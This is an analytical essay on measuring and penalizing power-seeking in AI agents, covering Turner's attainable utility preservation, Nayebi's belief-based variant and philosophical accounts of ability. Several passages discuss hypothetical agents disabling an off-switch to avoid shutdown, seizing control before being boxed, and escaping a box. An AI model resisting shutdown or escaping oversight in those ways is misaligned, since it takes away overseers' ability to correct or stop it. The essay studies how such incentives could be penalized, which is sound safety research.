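Turner's contrast depends on what the agent can *ensure*, so it doesn't settle whether reading the label is a gain in power. Reading it is a small version of the gain he described if we go by the agent's own beliefs, but no gain if we go by the true environment. His reply was about taking over a planet, and he didn't specify which to use.

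### What the penalty is for

Another argument starts from the harm a power penalty is meant to prevent. In his review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argued that, unless its utility function is "evil", an agent seems to have an incentive to hurt people only to become better able to achieve its own goals. An agent can gain ability by seizing someone else's factory, but reading a label takes nothing from anyone and doesn't move the gate. If the agent later presses the button, the gate moves and a penalty can apply then.

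The argument fits the gate well but doesn't cover every case. An agent that builds a useful tool from scrap takes nothing anyone wanted, yet designers who worry about power would still want to penalize it for doing so. Some discoveries also leave other people worse off. If an agent learns an administrator's password, the password still works, but the administrator can no longer rely on it to keep the agent out.

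The other argument from purpose is about caution. Suppose two agents face the same unlabelled panel, and only one knows the wiring. An overseer who treats the ignorant agent as less powerful is relying on it to stay ignorant, but it could experiment, find a manual or hear from the other agent. A careful overseer would assume that each agent will discover all its options, and so would give both the same rating.

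Omohundro (2008) gives some theoretical reason to expect agents to look for options they don't know about. He argued that almost all AI systems will have drives towards self-knowledge and self-improvement. A system that makes a good change to itself benefits for its entire future, so it has a strong motive to discover such changes, and a system without a good model of itself has a motive to build one through study. He was writing about what a system learns about itself, but the same reasoning seems to apply to useful facts about a control panel.

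But a motive to search doesn't ensure success. It is sensible to assume that an agent will find everything when the secret is on the back of the panel, but much less so when the agent would need to find one sequence among trillions. An overseer who assumed it in the second case would have to treat almost every agent as dangerous.

### Ignorance and chance

If power is measured by average optimal value, the captive surrounded by soldiers counts as powerful, and so does anyone buying a lottery ticket. Both conclusions are hard to accept. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some policy has the reader choosing a winning ticket, though it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win with high probability.

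The lottery also shows that average optimal value treats ignorance and chance differently. If the winning number is already in a sealed envelope when the reader picks a ticket, the best policy picks that number and is certain to win. If a fair machine draws the number afterwards, no policy can do better than chance. The reader's position seems the same in both cases, but the measure counts a win as certain in the first and very unlikely in the second.

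A defender can reply that the difference between the cases matters for safety, because someone could leak the contents of the envelope but not a number that doesn't exist yet. The measure counts real randomness as protection, but not secrecy alone. This is reasonable for planning security, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of power, since few people would call a ticket-buyer powerful because someone could cheat on their behalf.

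The same appendix describes an environment where the difficulty is more severe. From the starting point, half of the available actions lead to a left-hand junction and half to a right-hand one. The left junction has two exits, and half of the actions lead to each. The right junction has three exits. One action leads to the first, another leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third. The number of actions is a one followed by ten billion zeros. An agent that explores by trial and error will soon find three of the five exits but will almost certainly never find the other two.

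Suppose each exit has a random reward, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has learned nothing acts at random and gets 1/2 on average. Once it can reach the three common exits, it gets the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. If it knew all five, it would average 5/6. The rescaled average optimal value, the main measure in the case against counting discovery, is 5/6 at every stage. Turner and colleagues, whose paper supplies that measure, also define an alternative that does count discovery. This alternative, suboptimal power, uses the best policy the agent knows about, so it rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. They conclude that, intuitively, agents with limited abilities gain power by improving their policies.

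Average optimal value can also mislead a designer about this agent's movements, even when the agent learns nothing. The right junction has three exits and scores 3/4, while the left junction has two and scores 2/3. But an agent that knows only the common exits can get 2/3 at the left junction and 1/2 at the right. A penalty based on the best possible policy would therefore discourage the agent from moving to the right junction, even though it can do less there.

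*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems about power-seeking from optimal decision-makers to a wide range of decision-making procedures. This gives designers reason to worry about many agents that don't act optimally. But the result is about which agents have an incentive to seek power, and it doesn't settle which of the two ratings of the junctions to use.

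### An upper bound

A defender can grant all this and reply that safety calls for an upper bound. Whatever policy an agent comes up with for a goal is one of the policies that the maximum ranges over, so it can't do better than the best of them. This holds for each goal, and therefore for the average:

the agent's own average ability ≤ average optimal value

If designers keep the right-hand side low, the agent cannot exceed that level, whatever it learns. A measure of what the agent knows now doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may learn more later.

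This is a good argument for limiting the power available in a situation. Before installing a panel that can empty a reservoir, a designer should ask what the best-informed agent could do with it. The argument is weaker support for penalizing gains. As the agent in the last example learns, its own ability can rise from 1/2 to 5/6 while the bound stays the same, so a penalty on changes in the bound would never apply. The bound is also of little use when it stays high however well people guard the agent, as it does with the captive.

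However, an agent with a high rating may still be penalized for using its power. Another commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* imagined an agent that realizes, shortly before people put it in a box, that it could almost certainly seize control. The commenter asked whether the agent would be penalized more for seizing control or for letting itself be boxed. Turner answered that the penalty would be larger for seizing control, because this agent goes into the box if it does nothing. If the penalty is measured in the true environment, the agent would incur none for realizing that it could seize control, but a large one for doing so.

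However, the bound requires a true model of the environment, which neither the agent nor its designer has. The researchers who ran the sampling experiment knew there were ten outcomes because they had chosen that number. An agent that has found eight can't tell from its count that two are missing. Even a perfect model may not be enough in practice. In the same paper's block-world experiments, Salge and colleagues gave the agent an exact model, twelve possible actions and plans fifteen steps long, which makes about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. The agent tested 1,000 of them for each estimate.

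An agent's power can be bounded without knowing what its actions do. Turner and colleagues prove that power, on their rescaled measure, never exceeds the average reward of the best state in the environment. The example with two junctions has eight states, so with evenly spread rewards this upper bound is 8/9, fairly close to the true power of 5/6. But the bound is the same wherever the agent is and whatever it does, so a penalty based on it would always be zero.

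Sampling counts only the outcomes it has found, so its estimate can never exceed the true value. In the uneven case, it gave 0.97 nats after twenty tries, when the true figure was 2.30. A safety limit needs an upper bound, but this estimate is a lower bound. The estimate would also rise whenever the agent found another outcome, so the agent would still be penalized for discovery unless the designer could separate the part of the measured change due to the world from the part due to the model.

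## What attainable utility preservation charges for learning

Attainable utility preservation avoids part of this difficulty because it compares acting with doing nothing at the same moment and under the same world model. A change in the model therefore doesn't count as a change in attainable utility. Learning can still be penalized, but the size of the penalty depends on what the agent's model already contained and on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

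### The price of reading the label

The two auxiliary goals are again "open" and "shut." Each gives a reward of 1 when the gate reaches the right position, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9. Reading the label takes one step. The penalties below are averages over the two goals, before the designer multiplies them by λ.

Suppose the agent has the label in its world model. It doesn't know what the label says, but it knows that reading it would identify the buttons. If it reads now, it can press the correct button at the next step, which is worth 0.9 for either goal. If it does nothing now, it can read at the next step and press at the one after, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Reading therefore costs:

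|0.9 − 0.81| = 0.09

The penalty is only for getting the information one step earlier, because the comparison assumes that an agent that waits will go on to read the label anyway. If a step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1 per cent instead of 10, the penalty would be about 0.01, and without discounting it would be zero.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know there is a label and turns the panel over to clean it. Whether it turns the panel over or does nothing, it expects to have to guess at the next step, so both options are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the penalty for turning the panel over is 0. Then it sees the label, and its chance of success with an immediate press rises from 0.5 to 1. The agent is never penalized for this increase, because its model didn't predict it when the agent decided to clean the panel, and by the next step both sides of the comparison include what the agent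 has learned.

A before-and-after comparison would charge |1 − 0.5| = 0.5 for the same event.

AUP allows the jump because it uses a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state, not with having done nothing since the beginning. In a podcast interview with Filan, Turner said that an agent's action puts the world on a new default course, which includes how people react to the action. He wanted the penalty to account for those reactions.

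The agent's knowledge becomes part of the default in the same way. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which he wrote as TurnTrout, gives an example. An agent believes that a human has only a 0.1 per cent chance of switching it off, so disabling the off-switch would hardly change its prospects and carries a small penalty. Then it sees the human getting the switch ready. Shutdown now looks almost certain, so disabling the switch would greatly improve the agent's prospects for every goal it might pursue. The penalty rises to about 1.9, and the agent never takes an action with a penalty above 1. Seeing the human reach for the switch carries no penalty itself, but it changes the penalties for what the agent might do next.

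If the baseline were fixed at the beginning, the agent would continue to be penalized for its knowledge. Suppose it has read the label and is waiting. It can press at the next step, which is worth 0.9, whereas an agent that had never done anything would have to read the label first, which is worth 0.81. The penalty would be 0.09 at every step the agent waited, for as long as it remembered the wiring.

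The stepwise baseline can also, oddly, penalize an agent for undoing a change. Filan raised an example from work by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, in which an agent opens a door, letting in wind that will break a vase. Because the vase will now break by default, the agent incurs a penalty if it shuts the door again. Similarly, if the agent that stumbled on the label at the gate erased it and the wiring from its memory, it would go back to guessing, which is worth 0.45 instead of 0.9, so AUP would give it a penalty of 0.45 for forgetting something it had learned without penalty.

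### What would have happened anyway

The penalty of 0.09 also assumes that the label will still be there at the next step. If a painter is about to cover it, an agent that does nothing will have to guess, so waiting is worth 0.45 and the penalty for reading is |0.9 − 0.45| = 0.45. If a colleague is instead about to read the label aloud, the agent will know the wiring at the next step whatever it does, so the penalty is 0. The agent learns the same fact in each case, but the penalty depends on whether it would have learned that fact without acting.

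AUP penalizes an agent for avoiding shutdown for the same reason, since the agent keeps an ability it would otherwise have lost. The penalty is harder to defend when the ability comes from knowledge, because an agent that reads the label just before the painter arrives is no more dangerous afterwards than one that learns the label's contents from a colleague.

The penalty for reading also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the 2018 proposal, the agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps without discounting later rewards, alternating between averaging over what it might observe and choosing the best action in response. If the lookahead leaves room for only one more action, the agent can press correctly after reading but must guess after waiting, so the penalty for reading is 0.5. With room for two more actions, it can still read and press after waiting, so the penalty is 0. TurnTrout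 recommended a long lookahead, which would usually remove the penalty for an agent that knows about the label.

Designers also have to choose what counts as doing nothing. In the interview, Turner suggested that in limited environments, where the main worry is an agent breaking things, the comparison could use a default policy that maximizes power over a range of goals, though he would not use it in the real world. At the gate, reading the label leaves an aware agent best placed for both goals, so the penalty would be 0 for reading and 0.09 for standing still.

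In the proposal's grid-world experiments, one kind of agent learned the values of its auxiliary goals before it began learning under the penalty. An agent trained this way makes most of its discoveries before any penalty applies.

### Why ignorance makes a press cheaper

The label matters more to the price of the press, which is the only irreversible act in the example. Suppose the agent presses the button that in fact opens the gate. The charge depends on whether it is unaware of the label, knows about the label but hasn't read it, or has read it:

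| What the agent knows | "Open": press now, or wait | "Shut": press now, or wait | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the label | 0.5, or 0.45 | 0.5, or 0.45 | 0.05 |
| That it could read the label | 0.5, or 0.81 | 0.5, or 0.81 | 0.31 |
| The wiring | 1, or 0.9 | 0, or 0.9 | 0.5 |

The unaware agent believes it has an even chance of achieving either goal, whether it presses now or later. It gives up nothing by pressing now and gets that chance one step sooner, so the 0.05 is a penalty for a slight gain. An agent that knows it could read the label loses the chance to read it before choosing, which would have let it achieve either goal with certainty. An agent that has read the label knows that this press will achieve one goal and rule out the other.

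AUP penalizes the difference between acting and waiting, and an agent that can only guess loses little by acting. But the gate moves irreversibly whichever agent presses the button. If it holds back a reservoir, the unaware agent's penalty for flooding the valley is a tenth of the informed agent's. If λ is 1 and the task gives a reward of 0.2 for pressing either button, the unaware agent comes out 0.15 ahead, while the others would lose 0.11 and 0.3.

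Only uncertainty lowers the penalty, so a confident mistake doesn't reduce it. An agent may be certain that the left button opens the gate when the button actually shuts it. The agent then expects pressing left to achieve "open" and rule out "shut", so its penalty for pressing left is 0.5, the same as if it had read the label and was right.

Reading the label first also leads to a larger total penalty. An agent that reads the label and then presses incurs a penalty of 0.09 immediately and 0.5 one step later, for a discounted total of 0.54. If it knows about the label but guesses without reading it, it incurs a penalty of 0.31.

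If designers could calculate the penalty with the true wiring, these differences would disappear. The penalty would always be 0 for reading and 0.5 for pressing, as someone who doesn't count discovery as a gain in power would want.

Ignorance doesn't always lower the average penalty for pressing a button. If the agent knows the panel's wiring but the panel has a 50 per cent chance of being dead, pressing the opening button at once carries a penalty of 0.25. If the agent checks the supply first, the penalty for the press is 0.5 when the panel is live and 0 when it is dead, which also averages 0.25. Checking doesn't help the agent choose between the buttons, so the agent loses nothing by pressing without checking. The check carries no penalty, because the agent's expected value is 0.45 whether it checks now or waits.

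### Miles's question and expected evidence

In the discussion after Turner's 2020 talk, Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time if it is measured by optimal value. We would like to say that an agent gains power by getting out of its box, but if it can already think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have that power while it is still inside. Miles wanted to know how to separate current power from the potential for future power.

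TurnTrout called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. He answered that, because of conservation of expected evidence, an agent with consistent beliefs about the future doesn't expect its power to grow. It sees itself gaining or losing power only when something surprises it. If it thinks its box is too hard to escape and somebody lets it out, it will see itself as much more powerful only after it has been let out.

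Conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability, requires an agent's present belief to equal the average of the beliefs it could have after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece of evidence is. If it expected to become more confident on average, it should be more confident now. Before reading the label, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the left button opening the gate. Afterwards the probability will be either 1 or 0, which average to 0.5.

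The same rule applies to the boxed agent. Suppose being outside is worth 1 and being inside is worth 0, and the agent has a single plan with an 80 per cent chance of working. Its attainable utility is 0.8 before it acts. Success would raise that to 1 and failure would lower it to 0, so the average after the attempt is still 0.8. An agent that has no plan and expects no release starts at 0, and its attainable utility rises to 1 if somebody opens the box.

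This may seem to conflict with the ordinary observation that information is worth having, and that people can know this before they get it. The agent at the gate knows that reading the label will help. Turner's answer and this observation are about different quantities. Let u(a) be the payoff from action a, and o what the agent observes before it acts. Ignoring discounting:

value of deciding now = max over a of E[u(a)]

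value of observing first = E[max over a of E[u(a) | o]]

An agent that observes first can choose a different action for each observation, so observing first is never worth less than deciding now. The difference between the two is the value of information. At the gate, deciding now is worth 0.5 and observing first is worth 1, so the label is worth 0.5 to the agent.

Conservation of expected evidence implies that an agent cannot expect learning to raise or lower its estimate of a fixed action's value. Pressing left to open the gate is worth 0.5 before the agent reads the label and 1 or 0 afterwards, for an average of 0.5. The same is true of a plan that includes reading. "Read, then press the correct button" is worth 1 both before and after the agent reads. But the agent can expect the value of having to decide immediately to rise from 0.5 to 1.

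The difference is clearer if the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody has torn the label off. A plan to look for the label and press accordingly is worth (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. After looking, the agent finds that it can succeed either for certain or half the time, which also averages 0.75. It therefore expects no gain from looking if the starting point is the value of that plan, but a gain of 0.25 if the starting point is the value of deciding without looking, which is 0.5.

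An agent with the label in its model includes future learning in the value of waiting, so its AUP penalty for reading is only the 0.09 for speed. The unaware agent doesn't expect to find a label, so finding one is a surprise gain of the kind Turner described. AUP doesn't penalize this gain because it wasn't a predictable result of anything the agent chose to do.

Turner accepts Miles's point about an agent that already knows a good way out. But Turner's answer holds only if the agent's beliefs cover everything it might observe and the agent follows its best plan. An agent that expects to follow a poor plan can expect its attainable utility to fall.

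It also leaves out discoveries that come from thinking. An agent that works out an escape plan from facts it already had has received no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would make no such discoveries because it would have considered every plan from the start, but a real agent's attainable utility can rise without anything in the outside world causing it. Miles's agent can think of a good plan, so the moment when it first does so is arguably the one that matters, and expected evidence does little to account for that moment.

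### Belief-based AUP

Nayebi's design for correctable agents takes the other approach and compares beliefs at two moments. It concerns an assistant that can take an action on its own authority, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to approve the action or switch it off. The assistant's reward has five parts, with heavier weights on the earlier ones: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding impact and doing the task. Belief-based AUP is the part for avoiding impact. In the version that Nayebi posted in July 2025, the penalty is:

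(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here b is the assistant's belief state, or its probabilities over the possible states of the world, after it has made its own observation. The later belief state b′ follows its action and the human's reply. Each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1, and the formula averages the changes in the expected scores.

Nayebi mentions preserving a power supply as one possible auxiliary utility, which suits the example of the panel that may be dead. Let u be 1 if the panel is live and 0 if it is dead, and suppose the assistant considers the two equally likely. The human can see a warning lamp and will approve the assistant's proposal only if the panel is live. The assistant waits, and learns from the human's reply whether the panel is live. Its expected score was 0.5 and is now either 1 or 0, so the penalty is 0.5 whichever reply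 it gets, even though nobody has touched the power supply.

The penalty would be zero if the assistant averaged b′ over the possible replies before taking the difference. By conservation of expected evidence, the averaged belief would equal b, and |0.5 − 0.5| is 0. But Nayebi defines b′ by the action taken and the reply seen, so b′ is not an average. When the assistant plans ahead, it averages over replies only after taking the absolute value. The two equally likely penalties, |0.5 − 1| and |0.5 − 0|, are both 0.5, so the expected penalty is still 0.5.

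This reading is uncertain because Nayebi calls b′ a "predictive posterior" but gives no rule for calculating it. If "posterior" has its usual meaning, the assistant treats the reply as evidence about the panel, and the charge is 0.5. But one could also read the formula as using the reply only to predict what happens next. The assistant would then remain evenly divided about the panel, and the charge would be 0.

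The theorems fit the second reading better. Under one of them, every optimal assistant has a penalty of exactly zero, and the proof depends on there always being a truthful message that achieves this. With the panel, no message would achieve it if the human goes by the lamp whatever the assistant says. On the usual reading, the theorem therefore seems to need the extra condition that the human's reply gives the assistant no information about the auxiliary utilities.

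The problem remains in the multi-step version. Nayebi applies the same five-part reward in every round, using the assistant's beliefs at that point, and adds up the discounted results. The assistant would therefore incur a penalty whenever it received an informative reply. The multi-step theorem also counts any nonzero impact penalty as a safety failure, alongside lying and acting without approval. On the usual reading, an assistant that merely learned about the panel from its overseer would count as having failed.

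Under the current definitions, the charge also depends on how the assistant learns a fact. In each round the assistant makes its own observation first, and b already includes the result. If it sees the lamp for itself at the start of a round, both b and b′ reflect what it saw and the charge is 0. The charge is 0.5 only if it learns the same fact from the human's reply. An assistant that acts without waiting gets no reply, so it avoids this charge. Nayebi weights deference heavily enough to make waiting worthwhile anyway, but a designer who used the impact penalty alone would discourage the agent from asking.

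In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi replaces the baseline b with the belief that the assistant predicts for the next moment if it does nothing and the rest of the world carries on. This fixes an important flaw in the earlier formula, which could penalize the assistant for a failure it had no part in. Suppose the assistant knows that the panel is live and that its battery will run out during this step. The earlier formula would give a penalty of 1, while the revised one gives 0 because the failure also occurs in the baseline.

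But the revision doesn't remove the penalty for learning. If nothing is going to happen to the panel, the predicted belief under inaction is still 0.5, and the belief after the reply is still 1 or 0. The two differ because only the second includes the information in the reply. Ordinary AUP avoids this by letting the agent learn and respond later in both cases.

Belief-based AUP also treats the label differently from the panel. Suppose the auxiliary utility is 1 in any state where some button opens the gate. Some button does under both wirings, so the expected score is 1 before and after the assistant learns the wiring, and the charge is 0. To get the charge of 0.5 that a before-and-after comparison gave earlier, the designer must ask what the assistant can achieve by choosing one button without knowing the wiring. The formula instead scores each possible state and averages the scores. Nayebi's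 own examples also score states, one by whether someone could still switch the assistant off from there and another by whether the assistant's values are unchanged.

Reading the label helps the agent choose but doesn't change what is possible in any state it considers. Ordinary AUP therefore penalizes it by 0.09, while belief-based AUP, with auxiliary utilities of this kind, doesn't penalize it. Checking the panel doesn't help the agent choose, so ordinary AUP doesn't penalize it. But belief-based AUP with the same kind of utilities can penalize it by 0.5, because the check settles whether either outcome is possible.

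Nayebi suggests that designers of language models could estimate the attainable utility preservation penalty from distances between a model's internal representations. Those distances might also grow when the model learns facts that have no bearing on any auxiliary utility, unless designers train the distance measure to ignore such facts.

### When the agent learns it can do less

Penalizing losses as well as gains makes less sense when an agent merely gets bad news than when it breaks something. Suppose a before-and-after comparison measures the agent's chance of opening the gate, and the agent checks whether the panel is live. The charge depends on which changes the designer counts:

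| Changes that count | Panel is live (0.5 to 1) | Panel is dead (0.5 to 0) | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gains only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Losses only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Net change | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the penalty counts both gains and losses, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for finding out that it is less able than it thought, which is hard to justify when the penalty is meant for power. Counting only gains fixes this, but the agent still receives an average penalty of 0.25 for a check that doesn't change its average power. Any one-sided penalty has the same problem, because bad news doesn't offset the penalty for good news. If the designer counts the net change, the average penalty is zero, but the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for discovering that the panel is dead.

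Some commenters on TurnTrout's original proposal doubted that it should penalize gains at all. One worried that doing so could cripple an agent by pushing it towards worse solutions than safety requires. Another asked why accidentally helping a set of goals should be penalized as much as accidentally harming them. If the penalty for gains were dropped, an agent would no longer be penalized for good news, but it would also no longer be penalized for escaping shutdown. A before-and-after comparison would still penalize it for bad news.

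Turner later worked out a version that counts only gains and uses no auxiliary goals. He was concerned that an agent might become much better at its own goal while leaving its measured ability at the auxiliary goals unchanged. This version instead penalizes it for becoming better able to earn its own reward. It ignores reward that the agent collects immediately, so that finishing the task doesn't count as gaining power. In words, the penalty is:

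λ · (value at the next step after acting − value at the next step after waiting) / (value of the best action now − value of waiting now)

If the top line is negative, the penalty is zero. The bottom line makes the penalty large when the agent does whatever best serves its goal, even if one action changes its prospects only slightly.

Suppose the agent's own goal is to open the gate and it knows about the label. Its value at the next step is 1 if it reads now and 0.9 if it waits, because it would still have to read. The numerator of the penalty is therefore 0.1. Reading now is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.81, so the denominator is 0.09. The penalty for reading is 0.1λ/0.09, or about 1.11λ. With less discounting, the numerator and denominator shrink together. If each step of delay reduces value by 1 per cent, the penalty is still about 1.01λ, whereas in ordinary AUP it falls to about 0.01λ.

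If the agent doesn't know about the label, the penalty for turning the panel over is still 0, because the agent expects no gain. Pressing the button that opens the gate also carries no penalty, even if the agent has read the label. Once the gate is open, the agent has nothing left to earn, so its value at the next step falls from 1 to 0, and this version doesn't penalize losses. The agent is therefore penalized by more than λ for finding out which button releases the reservoir, but not for pressing it.

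This version handles the dead panel. The agent averages over what the check might show before it compares acting with waiting, so its expected value at the next step is 0.5 whether it checks or not. The agent is therefore not penalized for checking, whether the panel turns out to be live or dead.

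## Whether having an option requires knowing how to use it

A robber stands in front of a locked safe with 100 possible combinations, from 00 to 99. The combination is 57, but the robber doesn't know that. She can turn the dial freely, and turning it to 57 would open the door. She has the power to open the safe if power depends only on her situation, but she doesn't have it yet if power also depends on what she knows.

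Part of the disagreement comes from running three claims together:

- Some combination opens the safe.
- The robber knows that some combination opens it.
- The robber knows which combination opens it.

If she thinks the dial is an ornament, some combination opens the safe, but she doesn't know that. If she recognizes a working safe, she knows that one of the 100 combinations will open it but can only guess which. She can therefore make two separate discoveries, that the dial works and that the number is 57. The agent learned the second kind of thing from the label at the gate, since it already knew that one of the two buttons would open the gate.

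### Plans the robber could follow

Logicians have run into the same problem. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which has formulas for what agents can bring about. If r is the robber, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩◇open means that she has a strategy that eventually opens the safe, whatever anyone else does. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The logic assumes that agents always know which state they are in, so van der Hoek and Wooldridge extended it with operators for knowledge.

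The extension didn't solve the problem. Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* explains why with an example adapted from Schobbens. A banker sets the code of a safe. A robber then gets one attempt to open it, because a wrong code shuts the vault door and traps her inside. In the extended logic the robber still counts as able to open the safe, because of the strategy "if the code is 00, enter 00; if it is 01, enter 01", and so on. This strategy is a valid function from states to actions, but she can't follow it, since the vault looks the same to her whatever the code is.

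The usual repair is to allow only uniform strategies, which choose the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. Write s(q) for the action that strategy s picks in state q, and q ~ q′ if the agent can't distinguish q from q′. Then s is uniform if:

q ~ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′)

For a single attempt, a uniform strategy has to name one combination and use it in all 100 states.

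But "enter 57 whatever the code is" is also a uniform strategy, and once the banker has chosen 57, it works. The robber even knows that some strategy of this kind works. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, drew attention to the difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. If K means "the robber knows that" and s ranges over uniform strategies, one can write the three claims as:

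some combination works: ∃s (s opens the safe)

she knows that one does: K ∃s (s opens the safe)

she knows which: ∃s K (s opens the safe)

The last two formulas differ only in the order of their symbols. The robber knows something if it is true in every state she can't distinguish from the real one. K ∃s can therefore be true even if a different combination works in each of the 100 states, whereas ∃s K is true only if a single combination works in all of them. Jamroga and Ågotnes call the second, stronger kind of knowledge constructive, after constructive mathematics, in which one proves that an object exists by producing it.

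A card game from the 2004 work has the same structure. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. A player and an opponent each receive one card, and the player may keep hers or swap it for the card left over. If she holds the ace, keeping it wins against a king and swapping wins against a queen. She knows she has a winning move after every deal, but she doesn't know which move it is, so she wins only half the time if the deal is random.

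Requiring uniform strategies without requiring the agent to know which one works has an odd consequence. Suppose the robber is already in the vault when the owner sets the code, but she can't see the dial:

| | Before the owner sets the code | After the owner sets it | After the robber learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that may use facts she lacks would open the safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plan she could follow would open it | No | Yes | Yes |
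| She knows that such a plan exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| She knows which plan it is | No | No | Yes |

Before the owner of a safe chooses its code, no single combination is sure to open it. Once the owner has chosen, one combination is sure to work, so a robber gains a winning plan just by waiting, as Jamroga and Ågotnes point out. A power penalty based on the existence of a plan she could follow would apply to her when the owner set the code, even though she would be no closer to getting the money.

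Average optimal value avoids this, because its best policy can use facts the agent doesn't know. Anyone who wants to leave the robber's knowledge out of the measure has a reason to leave it out completely, because a measure that requires a plan she could follow, but ignores whether she could identify it, changes at the wrong time.

### How many tries she gets

Suppose now that a wrong combination does no harm and the robber can try one a minute. If she has one minute, not knowing the combination cuts her chance of success from 1 to 0.01. If she has k minutes, her chance is k/100, so she is certain to open the safe within 100 minutes. With that much time, her ignorance only delays her. She is equally likely to need any number of tries from 1 to 100, so she needs 50.5 on average, compared with one if she knows the combination.

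With 100 minutes, she can try 00, then 01, and so on until the door opens, and she knows that this plan works. She can therefore open the safe in the strongest of the three senses, provided that "knowing which" refers to the plan rather than the number. But she has to know that the dial works, because a robber who thinks it is an ornament might never try it.

The time limit therefore decides which of the two discoveries matters:

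| What she learns | Her chance of success with 1 minute | Her chance of success with 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| That the dial works | rises from 0 to 0.01 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| That the number is 57 | rises from 0.01 to 1 | stays at 1 |

The search also takes some memory. Jamroga and Ågotnes define strategies that depend only on the present state, partly because researchers believe that no algorithm can settle in general what agents with perfect memory and limited information can achieve. If the robber forgot every attempt and the dial didn't show the last number she tried, she would have to pick at random each time. Her chance of success in 100 minutes would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the dial did show that number, she could turn to the next one without remembering anything.

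Even without a deadline, ignorance reduces attainable utility if the measure discounts delay. If each minute multiplies the value of opening the safe by 0.99, knowing the combination is worth 0.99 and searching for it is worth about 0.63. With a multiplier of 0.9, the figures are 0.9 and 0.09. The designer's choice of discount rate therefore affects how much the agent's ignorance counts, much as a limit on thinking time determined which policies Turner's captive could find.

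How fast an agent can guess also matters. Trying all million combinations of a six-digit code would take nearly two years at one a minute, but under 17 minutes at a thousand a second. An overseer who relies on an agent not knowing a code needs to know how fast the agent can try codes and whether anything stops it after a few failures.

### What counts as an ability

Philosophers also disagree about how much knowledge an ability requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, substantially revised 2025) treats affordances as powers of things, such as the edibility of an apple, and abilities as powers that relate an agent to an action. On this usage, the safe can be openable even if the robber is not able to open it. The question is whether a power penalty should measure affordances or abilities.

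Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, because she did it. Intentional ability requires some control over the result. The robber who guesses 57 had the simple ability to open the safe, but with one try she lacked the intentional ability. Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough, and Mandelkern has objected to the view that there is a separate controlled sense of ability at all.

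Kenny's example with playing cards is closer to the gate. He can pick a red or black card from a pack on request, but he can't pick a red one on request, and he can't pick a black one on request either. Similarly, an agent that hasn't read the label can move the gate to one end or the other, but it can't open the gate on request or shut it on request. Kenny used the example against the idea that being able to do something means doing it in some suitable possible world. In any world where he picks a red or black card, he picks a red one or a black one, so that idea implies that he has at least one of the two narrower abilities.

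One reply is to require that the agent succeed reliably enough across a set of possible situations close to the actual one, instead of in a single possible situation. A robber who gets only one try fails this test if the nearby situations include ones where the safe has a different combination. Logicians similarly require that one plan work in every state the agent can't rule out, though the philosophers' version can allow some failures.

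Other theories can imply either that the robber can open the safe or that she can't. The oldest, the conditional analysis, holds that someone can do something if she would succeed by trying. The robber has one try and would probably fail, so she seems unable to open the safe. But Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that it is enough if there is a practically available action that would lead her to succeed if she tried it. Turning the dial to 57 looks like such an action. If it is available to her, she can open the safe without knowing the number. They don't define "practically available" in simpler terms, so their definition doesn't settle whether an action is available to someone who has no reason to choose it.

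An account that David Lewis left unpublished has the same gap. It says, roughly, that a person can do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and nothing is an obstacle to that action. Nothing physical stops the robber from turning the dial to 57, so whether she can open the safe depends on whether her ignorance is an obstacle. If it is, it is an odd one, since she could turn the dial to 57 by accident at any moment.

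Jaster's success view comes closest to providing the numbers a penalty needs. On this view, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. With one random guess, the robber opens the safe in 1 per cent of them. Suppose instead that she always guesses 57 because it is her house number. She then succeeds every time if the relevant situations all keep the safe set to 57, but only 1 per cent of the time if the setting varies. Someone still has to choose which facts to hold fixed, and lucky guesses caused the same problem for Turner's measure.

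According to the Sufficiency Thesis, ability implies knowing how. If that is true, the robber can't have the option without knowing how to use it. Stanley and Williamson reject the thesis. They hold that knowing how to do something is knowing that some particular way is a way to do it. They also deny that knowing how implies ability. A retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope seems to support them, since he may still know how to ski. Likewise, someone in a prison cell may know the combination of a safe across town but be unable to open it. So even if power requires knowledge, a penalty shouldn't treat knowing the combination as enough for power.

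Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and luck*, discuss a related proposal about social power, that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. This fits an heir who finds the safe already open better than it fits the robber, who does try to open it. Still, if control separates power from luck, a single correct guess counts as luck, while a planned search of all 100 combinations counts as power.

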